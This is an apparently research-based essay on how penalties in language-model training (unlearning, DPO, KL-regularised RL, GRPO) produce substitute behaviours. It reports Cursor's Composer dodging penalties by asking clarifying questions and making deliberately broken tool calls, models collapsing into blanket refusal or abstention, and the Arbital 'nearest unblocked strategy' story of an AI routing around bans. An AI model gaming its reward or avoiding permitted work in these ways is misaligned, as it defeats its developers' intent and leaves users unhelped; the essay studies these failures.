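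The version with whole answers worked better. On a combined score for forgetting and usefulness, it reached 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B when forgetting 5% of the authors, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model. On the 10% task, NPO was already close to the retrained model, at 0.63 against 0.65, and the new method scored 0.64. On the 1% task, the new method scored 0.49 and NPO 0.44, both far below the retrained model's 0.62.

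A wider penalty can also remove answers that the model should keep. Suppose a model retrained without data on Hsiao Yun-Hwa would still answer "English" 40% of the time, because many novelists write in English. A penalty that pushes the total probability of answers naming English down to 5% misplaces at least 35 percentage points of probability, however well it distributes the rest. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) prove the general bound in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. If the retrained model gives a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and training forces that total below α, the total variation distance between the two models is at least ρ − α. They call the choice between leaving paraphrases and removing legitimate answers the *suppression-scope dilemma*.

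Legitimate answers of this kind occur. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, trained a small model to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, then retrained it without any examples of certain categories. The retrained model still chose the correct category for 21% to 32% of the deleted messages, because it could infer the category from the names. When Wu and Lim replaced the names with meaningless codes, its accuracy on those messages fell to zero. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the deleted categories to zero would therefore go too far with the original names and match the retrained model only with the codes.

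Cong and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by estimating how much the forgotten data contributes to each answer's logit and subtracting only that amount. They train one small assistant model on the forget set plus similar data that should be retained, and another on the similar data alone. They then subtract the first assistant's logits from the main model's and add back the second's. On questions where forgotten and retained knowledge overlap, this method leaked 22.2% less forgotten content than an earlier logit-based method.

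### When "No" beats "Never" and "Yes" wins

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the penalised text, but DPO can shift probability to an answer that means the opposite of what the developer wants, even though its dataset specifies a preferred response. DPO's loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

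They showed it in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After brief ordinary training on the preferred replies, they applied DPO to a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings were safer. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other forms of "yes".

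This can happen only because a language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a shared feature vector by a vector that belongs to the token. A DPO step moves the feature vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the logit of every token whose own vector points that way. If every token had an independent logit, DPO would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the others alone, so "No" could only become more likely.

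An invented example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first number stands for agreement and the second for being an ordinary one-word reply. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1), which points towards agreement. The table shows one step of size 1 in that direction, with the token vectors held fixed.

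| Reply | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| "Yes" | (1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 126 times as likely, so DPO counts the step as a success.

The same thing can happen to safety training. Razin and colleagues wanted two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests to refuse more of them. They sampled two answers to each request and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models learned to prefer one refusal over another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new requests were similar.

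To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues propose the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

Here S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal feature vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores. The number of differences in wording did not predict these losses.

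Longer rejected responses tend to raise the score, so the researchers corrected it for length before using it to filter the refusal data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals, and so did keeping up to 15%, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is drastic, although training on hand-picked pairs with clearly different responses also worked. The score predicts only how much probability the preferred response will lose, not which responses will become more likely instead. Refusal rates fell even when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. A simple shift away from one meaning and towards its opposite doesn't explain this.

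In longer texts, squeezing adds to the losses caused by similar responses. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the result in Pythia-410M, a small model, on a dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35. That of preferred responses fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on rejected responses that were already improbable, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by about 1.2 instead. The gap between preferred and rejected responses still widened, but by less.

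### Learning from bad examples alone

In *Negating Negatives* (2024), Duan, Yi and colleagues made an early attempt to train a chatbot to be harmless using only responses that people had marked as harmful. They argued that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones. Many "preferred" answers in a widely used safety dataset were toxic, so training on them could reinforce toxicity.

Penalising only the harmful answers worked poorly, so the method also samples 11 answers to each prompt from the model itself. It raises the average log-probability of these answers, relative to a reference model, while lowering that of the harmful one. Averaging limits the damage if some of the samples are bad.

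They tested it on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. An automatic harmfulness score, on which lower is better, fell from 1.36 to −4.27, and GPT-4 preferred the new answers to Alpaca's 62% of the time. When they removed the sampled answers, which makes the loss essentially the NPO loss, the score fell only to −0.91 and GPT-4 preferred the new answers 34% of the time.

However, Duan and colleagues had given the untrained chatbot extra instructions while sampling its answers, including moral ones, to make them varied and less harmful. Without those instructions, harmfulness hardly improved (1.09), and GPT-4 preferred the new answers only 22% of the time. A supply of acceptable alternatives therefore stabilised the training. People labelled only bad answers, but the written instructions provided much of the information about what to do instead.

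### A narrow penalty with broad effects

A penalty on one kind of response can also change how a model behaves on other topics. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals on a single topic and used NPO to make them less likely. A developer might do this for a security tool that has to discuss attacks. The table gives Mistral-7B's refusal scores, out of 100, before and after two such interventions.

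| Topic of the request | Original model | After unlearning refusals on cybersecurity | After unlearning refusals on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |

Penalising refusals about cybersecurity mainly affected that topic and safety. Penalising refusals about safety made the model more compliant on almost every topic, and its cybersecurity score fell even lower than its safety score. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point, so a general breakdown did not cause the change in compliance.

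Looking for an explanation, Mushtaq and colleagues found that in an early layer of the original model, the representation of cybersecurity requests overlapped mostly with that of safety requests, while the representation of safety requests overlapped with those of all the other topics. This matches the pattern in the table, though two interventions are too few to establish a rule. When they also trained the model on refusals from the other topics, its cybersecurity score recovered fully, but its bias score rose only to 56.5.

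Training the model directly on compliant answers had similarly broad effects, so these effects are not specific to penalties. The change the researchers measured, a lower willingness to refuse, is also milder than the malicious behaviour that "emergent misalignment" usually refers to.

They first trained only a small set of added parameters to make their second model, Qwen2.5-7B, stop refusing safety requests. The model paraphrased its refusals as computer code instead. It complied only after they trained all of its parameters, which also lowered its bias score from 100 to 62 and its toxicity score from 100 to 71.

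### What decides the outcome

How much probability a penalty removes doesn't determine which of these outcomes follows. Wu and Lim compared unlearning methods that had suppressed the forgotten categories about equally and found that they still differed markedly in how closely they matched the retrained model.

Whether the model stays fluent depends mainly on how long the penalty keeps changing it and on what preserves its other behaviour. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) reports that, during unlearning, a model can stop reproducing a political narrative before the quality of its text breaks down, so the usable versions come from the middle of training. Gradient ascent passes through this stage quickly. NPO slows down as training proceeds, and including data the model should retain can make the stage last longer.

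Within that stretch, a paraphrase replaces the penalised answer if the model's next most likely answers have the same meaning and the penalty doesn't cover them. An opposite answer becomes more likely when the penalty works against the meaning the developer wants to keep. This can happen when both responses in a pair share that meaning, or when the model represents the penalised behaviour much like one that should stay.

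A developer who penalises a stored list of answers that open with "Great question!" could see any of these outcomes. A light penalty would probably lead to "Good question!", and a relentless one to nonsense. Training the chatbot on pairs that favour "Good question!" over "Great question!" might even make it dismissive, because "Great" is a stronger form of "Good", just as "Never" is of "No".

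## When a penalty sits beside another reward

Developers usually subtract a penalty from a reward that measures something else, such as whether code passes its tests or how highly a reward model rates an answer. Permitted responses would all score the same under the penalty alone, but the other reward gives them different scores, and these differences help determine which response replaces the forbidden behaviour.

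### Small differences in score, large differences in probability

Suppose the chatbot's developer uses a reward model that rates flattery slightly too highly. It gives 0.70 to "Great question!", 0.65 to "What a thoughtful question!", 0.60 to "Good question!" and 0.50 to an answer with no preamble. The developer subtracts 1 only from "Great question!", which lowers its score to −0.30. The reference probabilities are 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, as in the earlier example.

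The earlier rule for the ratio between any two responses y₁ and y₂ under the best policy still applies:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Under a penalty-only reward, the last term was zero for any two permitted responses. With another reward added, it grows as β shrinks.

| β | "Great question!" | "Good question!" | Straight to the answer | "What a thoughtful question!" |
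|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 46.9% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 77.3% | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| 0.02 | ~0% | 38.1% | 0.05% | 61.9% |
| 0.01 | ~0% | 4.8% | ~0% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% | ~100% |

At small β, the most likely opening is the one the reference model used least, because it scores highest among those that escape the penalty. Its score is only 0.05 higher than that of "Good question!", but at β = 0.001 that difference multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with the same β in which a difference of 0.1 produces a factor of more than 2.6 × 10^43. No realistic preference in the reference model could offset factors this large.

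If the rarer of two responses scores higher, the two are equally likely only when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Above that value the more familiar response is more likely, and below it the higher-scoring one is. For the two compliments in the table, the value is about 0.025. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 options, including a group with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the policy would switch from one group to the other at a β of about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

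Under a penalty-only reward, multiplying the penalty by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. With the second reward in this example, the two changes lead to different policies. Raising the penalty to 10 at β = 1 almost eliminates "Great question!" and gives the other openings, in the table's order, 76%, 14% and 11%, close to the filtered model's 75%, 15% and 10%. Lowering β to 0.1 also eliminates the phrase, but gives the others 77%, 6% and 17%. A developer who lowers β to enforce a ban therefore also magnifies the effect of every small difference in the other reward.

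Some researchers swap the two distributions in the KL penalty, hoping that this *forward KL* will preserve rare responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each response a probability of β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their original proportions to one another. With the scores above and β = 0.01, "What a thoughtful question!" would still have a probability of 93%, and the forbidden phrase would have 0.6%.

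GRPO can magnify small differences further when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the chatbot no longer writes "Great question!", and in a group of eight responses, six open with "Good question!" and two with "What a thoughtful question!" The rewards differ by only 0.05, but the six get an advantage of −0.58 and the two get +1.73. A penalty of 1 produced the same advantages earlier, when six of eight responses broke the rule, so the algorithm now pushes down "Good question!" as hard as it once pushed down the banned phrase. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a software engineering model without this division, because dividing leaves small behavioural differences "massively upweighted" when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

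The developer may not know that such a difference exists. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the "Nerdy" reward only after comparing outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

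### Is the objective "designed to mode collapse"?

GX-Chen and colleagues make this claim in their paper's title and apply it to two situations. In one, rewards differ and β is small, as in the bottom rows of the table. The best policy then puts nearly all its probability on one response, so even perfect training would remove the variety.

In the other, all correct answers earn the same reward, and the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among them. Kruszewski and colleagues accept the same mathematics but regard keeping those proportions as preserving diversity.

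The two sides disagree about what counts as diverse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) defines diversity collapse as occurring only when the distribution *among correct answers* degenerates. By this definition, a reference model that solves a problem one way 99% of the time and another way 1% of the time loses no diversity in perfect training. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability, so the same model fails their test both before and after training.

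Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, set a stricter standard, that every correct solution should be equally likely, because this makes the model more robust. Suppose conditions change and one of three acceptable responses stops working. If the model gave them probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, it could be left with only 25% on responses that still work. If it gave each a third, it would keep 67% whichever one failed. Lochab and colleagues prove that only the uniform distribution does best in the worst case.

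This standard suits a mathematics problem, where a checker accepts only correct solutions, but it doesn't suit a bare prohibition. A rule against "Great question!" gives the top score to almost every possible string, and nearly all of those are gibberish, so a chatbot that made all permitted responses equally likely would almost always write nonsense. The definition used by GX-Chen and colleagues has the same problem here, because every permitted string counts as a "high-reward" response. When a reward only penalises, only the reference model separates good answers from nonsense, so there is a strong case for keeping the relative probabilities it gives to permitted responses. Equalising probabilities becomes reasonable once a second reward identifies the good answers.

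GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with equal rewards also fits their theory less well than it first appears to. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without a correction to the reward ended up giving only one of the numbers, while many of the runs with the correction kept giving both. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model already gave more often, so a few must have settled on 2.

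But by their formula, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. A run that gives only 1s might be close to the optimum if the base model hardly ever wrote 2, but a run that gives only 2s can't be, because the base model wrote 1 more often. The training process, not the objective, must have produced that result. Lochab and colleagues found the same thing in a small simulation without a KL penalty. They started with equal probabilities for all the correct responses, and GRPO still concentrated on one of them, which varied with the responses that happened to appear in the first samples.

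When the KL penalty is strong enough to determine the outcome, the result depends heavily on how varied the reference model's answers are. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the untrained model scored 0.91 on their measure of variety among correct answers. With β = 0.3, the trained model scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same β gave a variety score of only 0.10, and the model solved 21% of problems within eight attempts. A method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training solved 82% but had even less variety, at 0.04. A strong KL penalty can therefore preserve variety with almost no loss of performance on one task and prevent most of the learning on another.

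So the title is accurate when β is small and rewards are unequal, which is how many developers train models. When rewards are equal, it is accurate only if the reader already considers the reference model too narrow. Even with unequal rewards, collapse isn't certain in practice, because training may stop long before the optimum. Cursor trained Composer 2 with a reward for correct code plus rewards and penalties for style and behaviour, and both its average performance and its best result over several attempts kept improving. That is evidence against a loss of problem-solving range, though the best result can improve even if the model always solves a task the same way.

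### The nearest unblocked strategy

The chatbot in the table responds to a ban on one compliment by adopting another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online encyclopedia article, describes this as a general problem for AI safety. If developers penalise a system's best option, X, its next best option may be X′, the most similar option that the penalty misses.

The article illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers subtract 100 points for administering the drug. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the banned list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. After the last patch, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes more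 capable and finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

This argument depends on three premises. First, the system must search effectively for high-scoring options, so that whatever made X attractive also leads it to X′. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to check all the neighbours of X. A developer who banned the centre square in noughts and crosses could check that no other square was a near-equivalent, but nobody can check everything an AI might do in the real world. Third, the penalty must cover less than its developers intended, because they can't define exactly what they value. A chess program's developers don't face this problem, since the rules define a win completely.

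Whether a narrow penalty leads to a loophole or an improvement depends largely on the other reward. All three premises hold in the table: training at small β strongly favours the highest score, flattery has countless wordings, and the penalty covers only one. These premises don't guarantee a loophole, because the formula selects the highest-scoring permitted response, which resembles the banned one only if similar responses have similar scores. If the reward model had given 0.66 to the answer with no preamble, the same ban at a small β would have produced a chatbot that went straight to the point.

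A flat penalty can also produce substitutes, without any search for a high score. "Good question!" becomes the most common phrase because it was already the second most common. But a rare substitute can grow much more if it scores slightly higher than the alternatives. "What a thoughtful question!" could grow only from 4% to 10% in the filtered model, but a slightly higher score takes it to 95% or more. Developers are less likely to anticipate a substitute that was rare before training.

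They may not see it early in training either, because an on-policy algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples. A response with a 4% probability appears in 28% of groups of eight, but a one-in-a-million response appears in one group in 125,000. So a ban can seem to have worked until a longer run, or a model with different tendencies, produces an option that no earlier test contained. This is a milder version of the Arbital story, in which the set of options expands.

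In the comments on the article, one reader accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it described a real dispute. The reader thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises an explicit goal while ad hoc penalties exclude some bad solutions, because that approach looked "totally doomed". The author suspected that advanced systems would end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway, even if they were designed to act on human approval. Developers have since adopted the approach that the reader considered unlikely, at least for less powerful systems. Composer 2's training, for example, included penalties for specific bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. However, its developers could watch for new problems and change the rewards, an option that the AI in the story eventually takes away.

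A more hopeful response is to have the system treat each penalty as evidence of what its developers want. Given penalties for "Great question!", "Good question!" and "Excellent question!", a model might learn not to praise the user's question at all, and so avoid "What a thoughtful question!" without a fourth penalty. This works if the intended rule is also the easiest one to learn from the examples. But a model could avoid all three penalties by never writing the word "question", or by leaving exclamation marks out of its first sentence, and neither rule would stop it from opening with "How perceptive of you."

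The Arbital article argues that examples are unlikely to be enough. The set of molecules that count as "poisonous" has a very complicated boundary, even though the word seems simple to people, and the article argues that the same is true of "low-value" behaviour. It therefore recommends limiting an AI to approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones one by one. The unlearning experiments suggest that models do generalise from penalties, but not reliably in the intended way. Penalising one sentence did not carry over to its paraphrases, and penalising some refusals weakened others.

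### A coding model that asked questions instead of editing

Composer, Cursor's coding model, provides a documented case of substitution. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on real users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

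Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise editing.

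A simplified reward shows how this can happen. If a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2. At β = 0.01, this 0.2 difference favours asking by a factor of about 500 million. In this example, editing still has the higher expected reward whenever an edit is more likely to be good than bad. Composer's actual reward evidently had no such threshold, although Jackson and colleagues don't explain why.

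Cursor also reports a more direct loophole. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. More generally, penalising only what a monitor detects can leave the underlying behaviour in place.

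A clarifying question asked instead of making an edit, or a broken tool call made instead of attempting the task, resembles the penalised behaviour much less than cocaine resembles heroin. Both substitutes occur in the same situation as the penalised behaviour and, like a refusal, let the model avoid a task at which it might fail. Similarity to the penalised behaviour is therefore a poor guide to where to look for a substitute when doing less is an easy way to escape the penalty.

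For verbal habits, the evidence is weaker. OpenAI describes the other overused creature words as part of the same habit as the goblins, and doesn't suggest that suppressing the goblins caused them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion on models from eight developers and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Developers can also change a model without renaming it, as Xiaomi did when it replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version three days after its release. To show that one stock phrase had replaced another, a researcher would need samples from both versions and would have to count other phrases as well as the suppressed one.

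Composer 2 also developed shortcuts, though their cause is less clear. During training, it began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools, and Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. The training included a length penalty that counted thinking tokens, so putting reasoning in comments could have reduced the penalty. But the penalty also counted other kinds of output, and Cursor doesn't say what caused the habit.

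## Refusing, abstaining and stopping early

A *null response* is an action that avoids the penalty in nearly every situation, such as refusing, saying "I don't know" or doing nothing. "I can't help with that" avoids penalties for flattery, wrong dates, broken code and dangerous advice, whereas "Good question!" can only replace another opening compliment. Composer could ask a clarifying question about almost any request, so asking was a more dependable way to avoid penalties than any particular edit.

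### One refusal against a hundred answers

Suppose a developer penalises a different fault on each of 100 prompts. On each prompt, the model initially shows the fault 60% of the time, gives a good answer that suits only that prompt 39% of the time, and refuses 1% of the time. The reward is −1 for the fault and 0 for everything else. If every response had a separate logit on every prompt, good answers would end up far more common than refusals, since each starts out 39 times as likely as the refusal.

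But a model uses many of the same parameters whenever it refuses. In the extreme case, all 100 prompts share a single refusal logit. By the softmax gradient from earlier, a step of size 1 raises the logit of each prompt's good answer by 0.39 × 0.6, or about 0.23. Each prompt raises the refusal logit by only 0.006, but together the 100 prompts raise it by 0.6. Over four such steps, the probability of refusing rises from 1% to 1.9%, 4.3%, 16% and then 87%.

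The reciprocals from the four-response model imply that, with very small steps, a refusal shared by 100 prompts competes as if it were 100 times as likely. It therefore beats the good answers if its starting probability is above 0.39%.

Real refusals share only some of their parameters, so their advantage is smaller than this. Li, Pandey and Chen found the same effect in a trained network. In their multiplication experiment, a wrong answer did much better when it was acceptable on every problem than when it was acceptable on only one.

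### How confident a model must be to answer

For questions with right and wrong answers, we can calculate when a null response is the better choice. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −c, and "I don't know" 0. A model that is right with probability q can expect q − c(1 − q) from answering, which is positive only when

q > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such a threshold and the matching penalty in their instructions. (The paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

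Under a penalty-only reward, a right answer earns 0, the same as "I don't know". If a wrong answer is penalised by c and the model has probability q of being right, answering has an expected reward of −c(1 − q). This is negative unless the model is certain, so "I don't know" is the best response to every other question. A milder penalty doesn't change this. Even with c = 0.01, a model that is 99.9% sure has a higher expected reward if it abstains.

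This seems to contradict the filtered model, which keeps right answers and "I don't know" in their original ratio. If the reference model answers 30% of questions correctly, answers 65% wrongly and abstains on 5%, the filtered model answers 86% correctly and abstains on 14%. But to match the filtered model, the trained model would have to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. It can memorise which are wrong for the training questions. On a new question where it can't make that distinction, training can only make it more or less likely to answer, and making it less likely always reduces the expected penalty.

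A developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c and "I don't know" earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence exceeds (a + c)/(1 + c). In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

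| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B abstains | Granite 2B is right | Qwen 4B abstains | Qwen 4B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The pattern fits the formula well, considering that the test set had only about 100 questions. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 47% right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the required confidence rose above its average accuracy. The weaker model therefore abstains far more under the same reward.

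Granite also lost very little reward by moving to 100% abstention. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", always abstaining earns 0.30 per question, while the more selective version from the row above would have earned 0.32. That difference is too small to detect on 100 questions.

### Declining questions the model could answer

A model over-abstains when it declines questions even though answering them has a positive expected reward. In a clear example from *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The reward was +1 for a right solution and 0 for "I don't know", and the penalty for an error ranged from 0 to 20.

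With penalties between 1 and 5, the model declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and its wrong answers fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

With a penalty of 20, a model should answer only when it is at least about 95% confident. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored that model with a penalty of 20, it earned 0.56 per puzzle, while a model that declines every puzzle earns 0. Training that ended in universal abstention had therefore stopped at a much worse policy than the model could have learned.

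A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this result. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If 30% of the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 20% of the rest, answering everything earns an average of −1.30 per question. Declining everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns +0.24. Most of the possible improvement comes from becoming less willing to answer, which is also easier to learn than telling the questions apart.

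Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, tested this explanation with Qwen2.5-1.5B and short factual questions. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 questions that the model had not trained on and could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

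They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. So the model had learned to refuse hard questions and generalised this to easy ones. During such a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

These runs included a KL penalty, which should have pulled the model back towards answering. If p is the probability of answering, v its logit and v₀ the logit in the reference model, the pull on v has the strength

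β · p(1 − p) · (v₀ − v)

The last factor grows as the model moves away from the reference model, but p(1 − p) shrinks much faster. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the pull is about 0.5β when p has fallen to 50% and only 0.009β when it has fallen to 0.1%. The push from the reward also shrinks with p(1 − p), so the model gets stuck. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps before it began answering again.

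Che and colleagues' theory predicts no collapse if answering everything earns points or if each question has its own parameters. For their experiments, they deliberately chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points. They didn't test refusals in free-form text, where no single token determines whether the model refuses.

### How group averages reward abstention

GRPO also pushes the model towards abstaining. If seven of eight sampled answers are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65.

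In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions most influenced how their models learned to abstain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, abstentions rose from 6.0% to 53.6%, and right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. A version that earned 1 for right answers and 0 otherwise got 56.3% right, so the abstaining version was declining some questions it could have learned to answer. With the smallest batches, of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, so all rewards were equal and learning stopped.

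Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got better results with the same rewards in *TruthRL*, where they also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. Across four sets of factual questions, wrong answers fell on average from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. When the model could consult retrieved documents, right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

Wei and colleagues attribute the balance to groups with at least one right answer, which they say discourage abstention. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, however, abstaining gets a negative advantage only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention still has an advantage of +0.90. Whether a model learns to abstain more or less therefore depends on how often it answers the training questions correctly, and retrieved documents help it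 do so.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also prevents the model from learning how cautious it should be. In any group with only two kinds of outcome, the advantages are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, removed the division and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a confidence target in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. With the division in place, changing the target had almost no effect.

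### Ending early

When an agent can influence how many steps a task lasts, the sign of the reward matters too, because the agent usually earns nothing after the task ends. Suppose every step earns −1 and finishing the task takes ten steps. If the agent can quit after one step, it does best by quitting, for a total reward of −1 rather than −10. If the developer adds 2 to every reward, each step earns +1 instead, and the agent does best by never finishing.

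*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined this bias in imitation learning. In the method it studied, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an expert would have taken a given action, and the agent earns more when D is high. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive.

In one example, an expert moves from a first state to a second, and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a well-trained discriminator rewards these two moves with about 0.69 and 1.10, and gives almost nothing for going back. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the expert collects 1.78. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before continuing to the goal collects 2.44, so it outscores the expert by taking longer.

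They also replaced the discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, which gave every step the same positive reward. In Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot has to stay upright, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any information about the expert, because most of the task was staying in the simulation.

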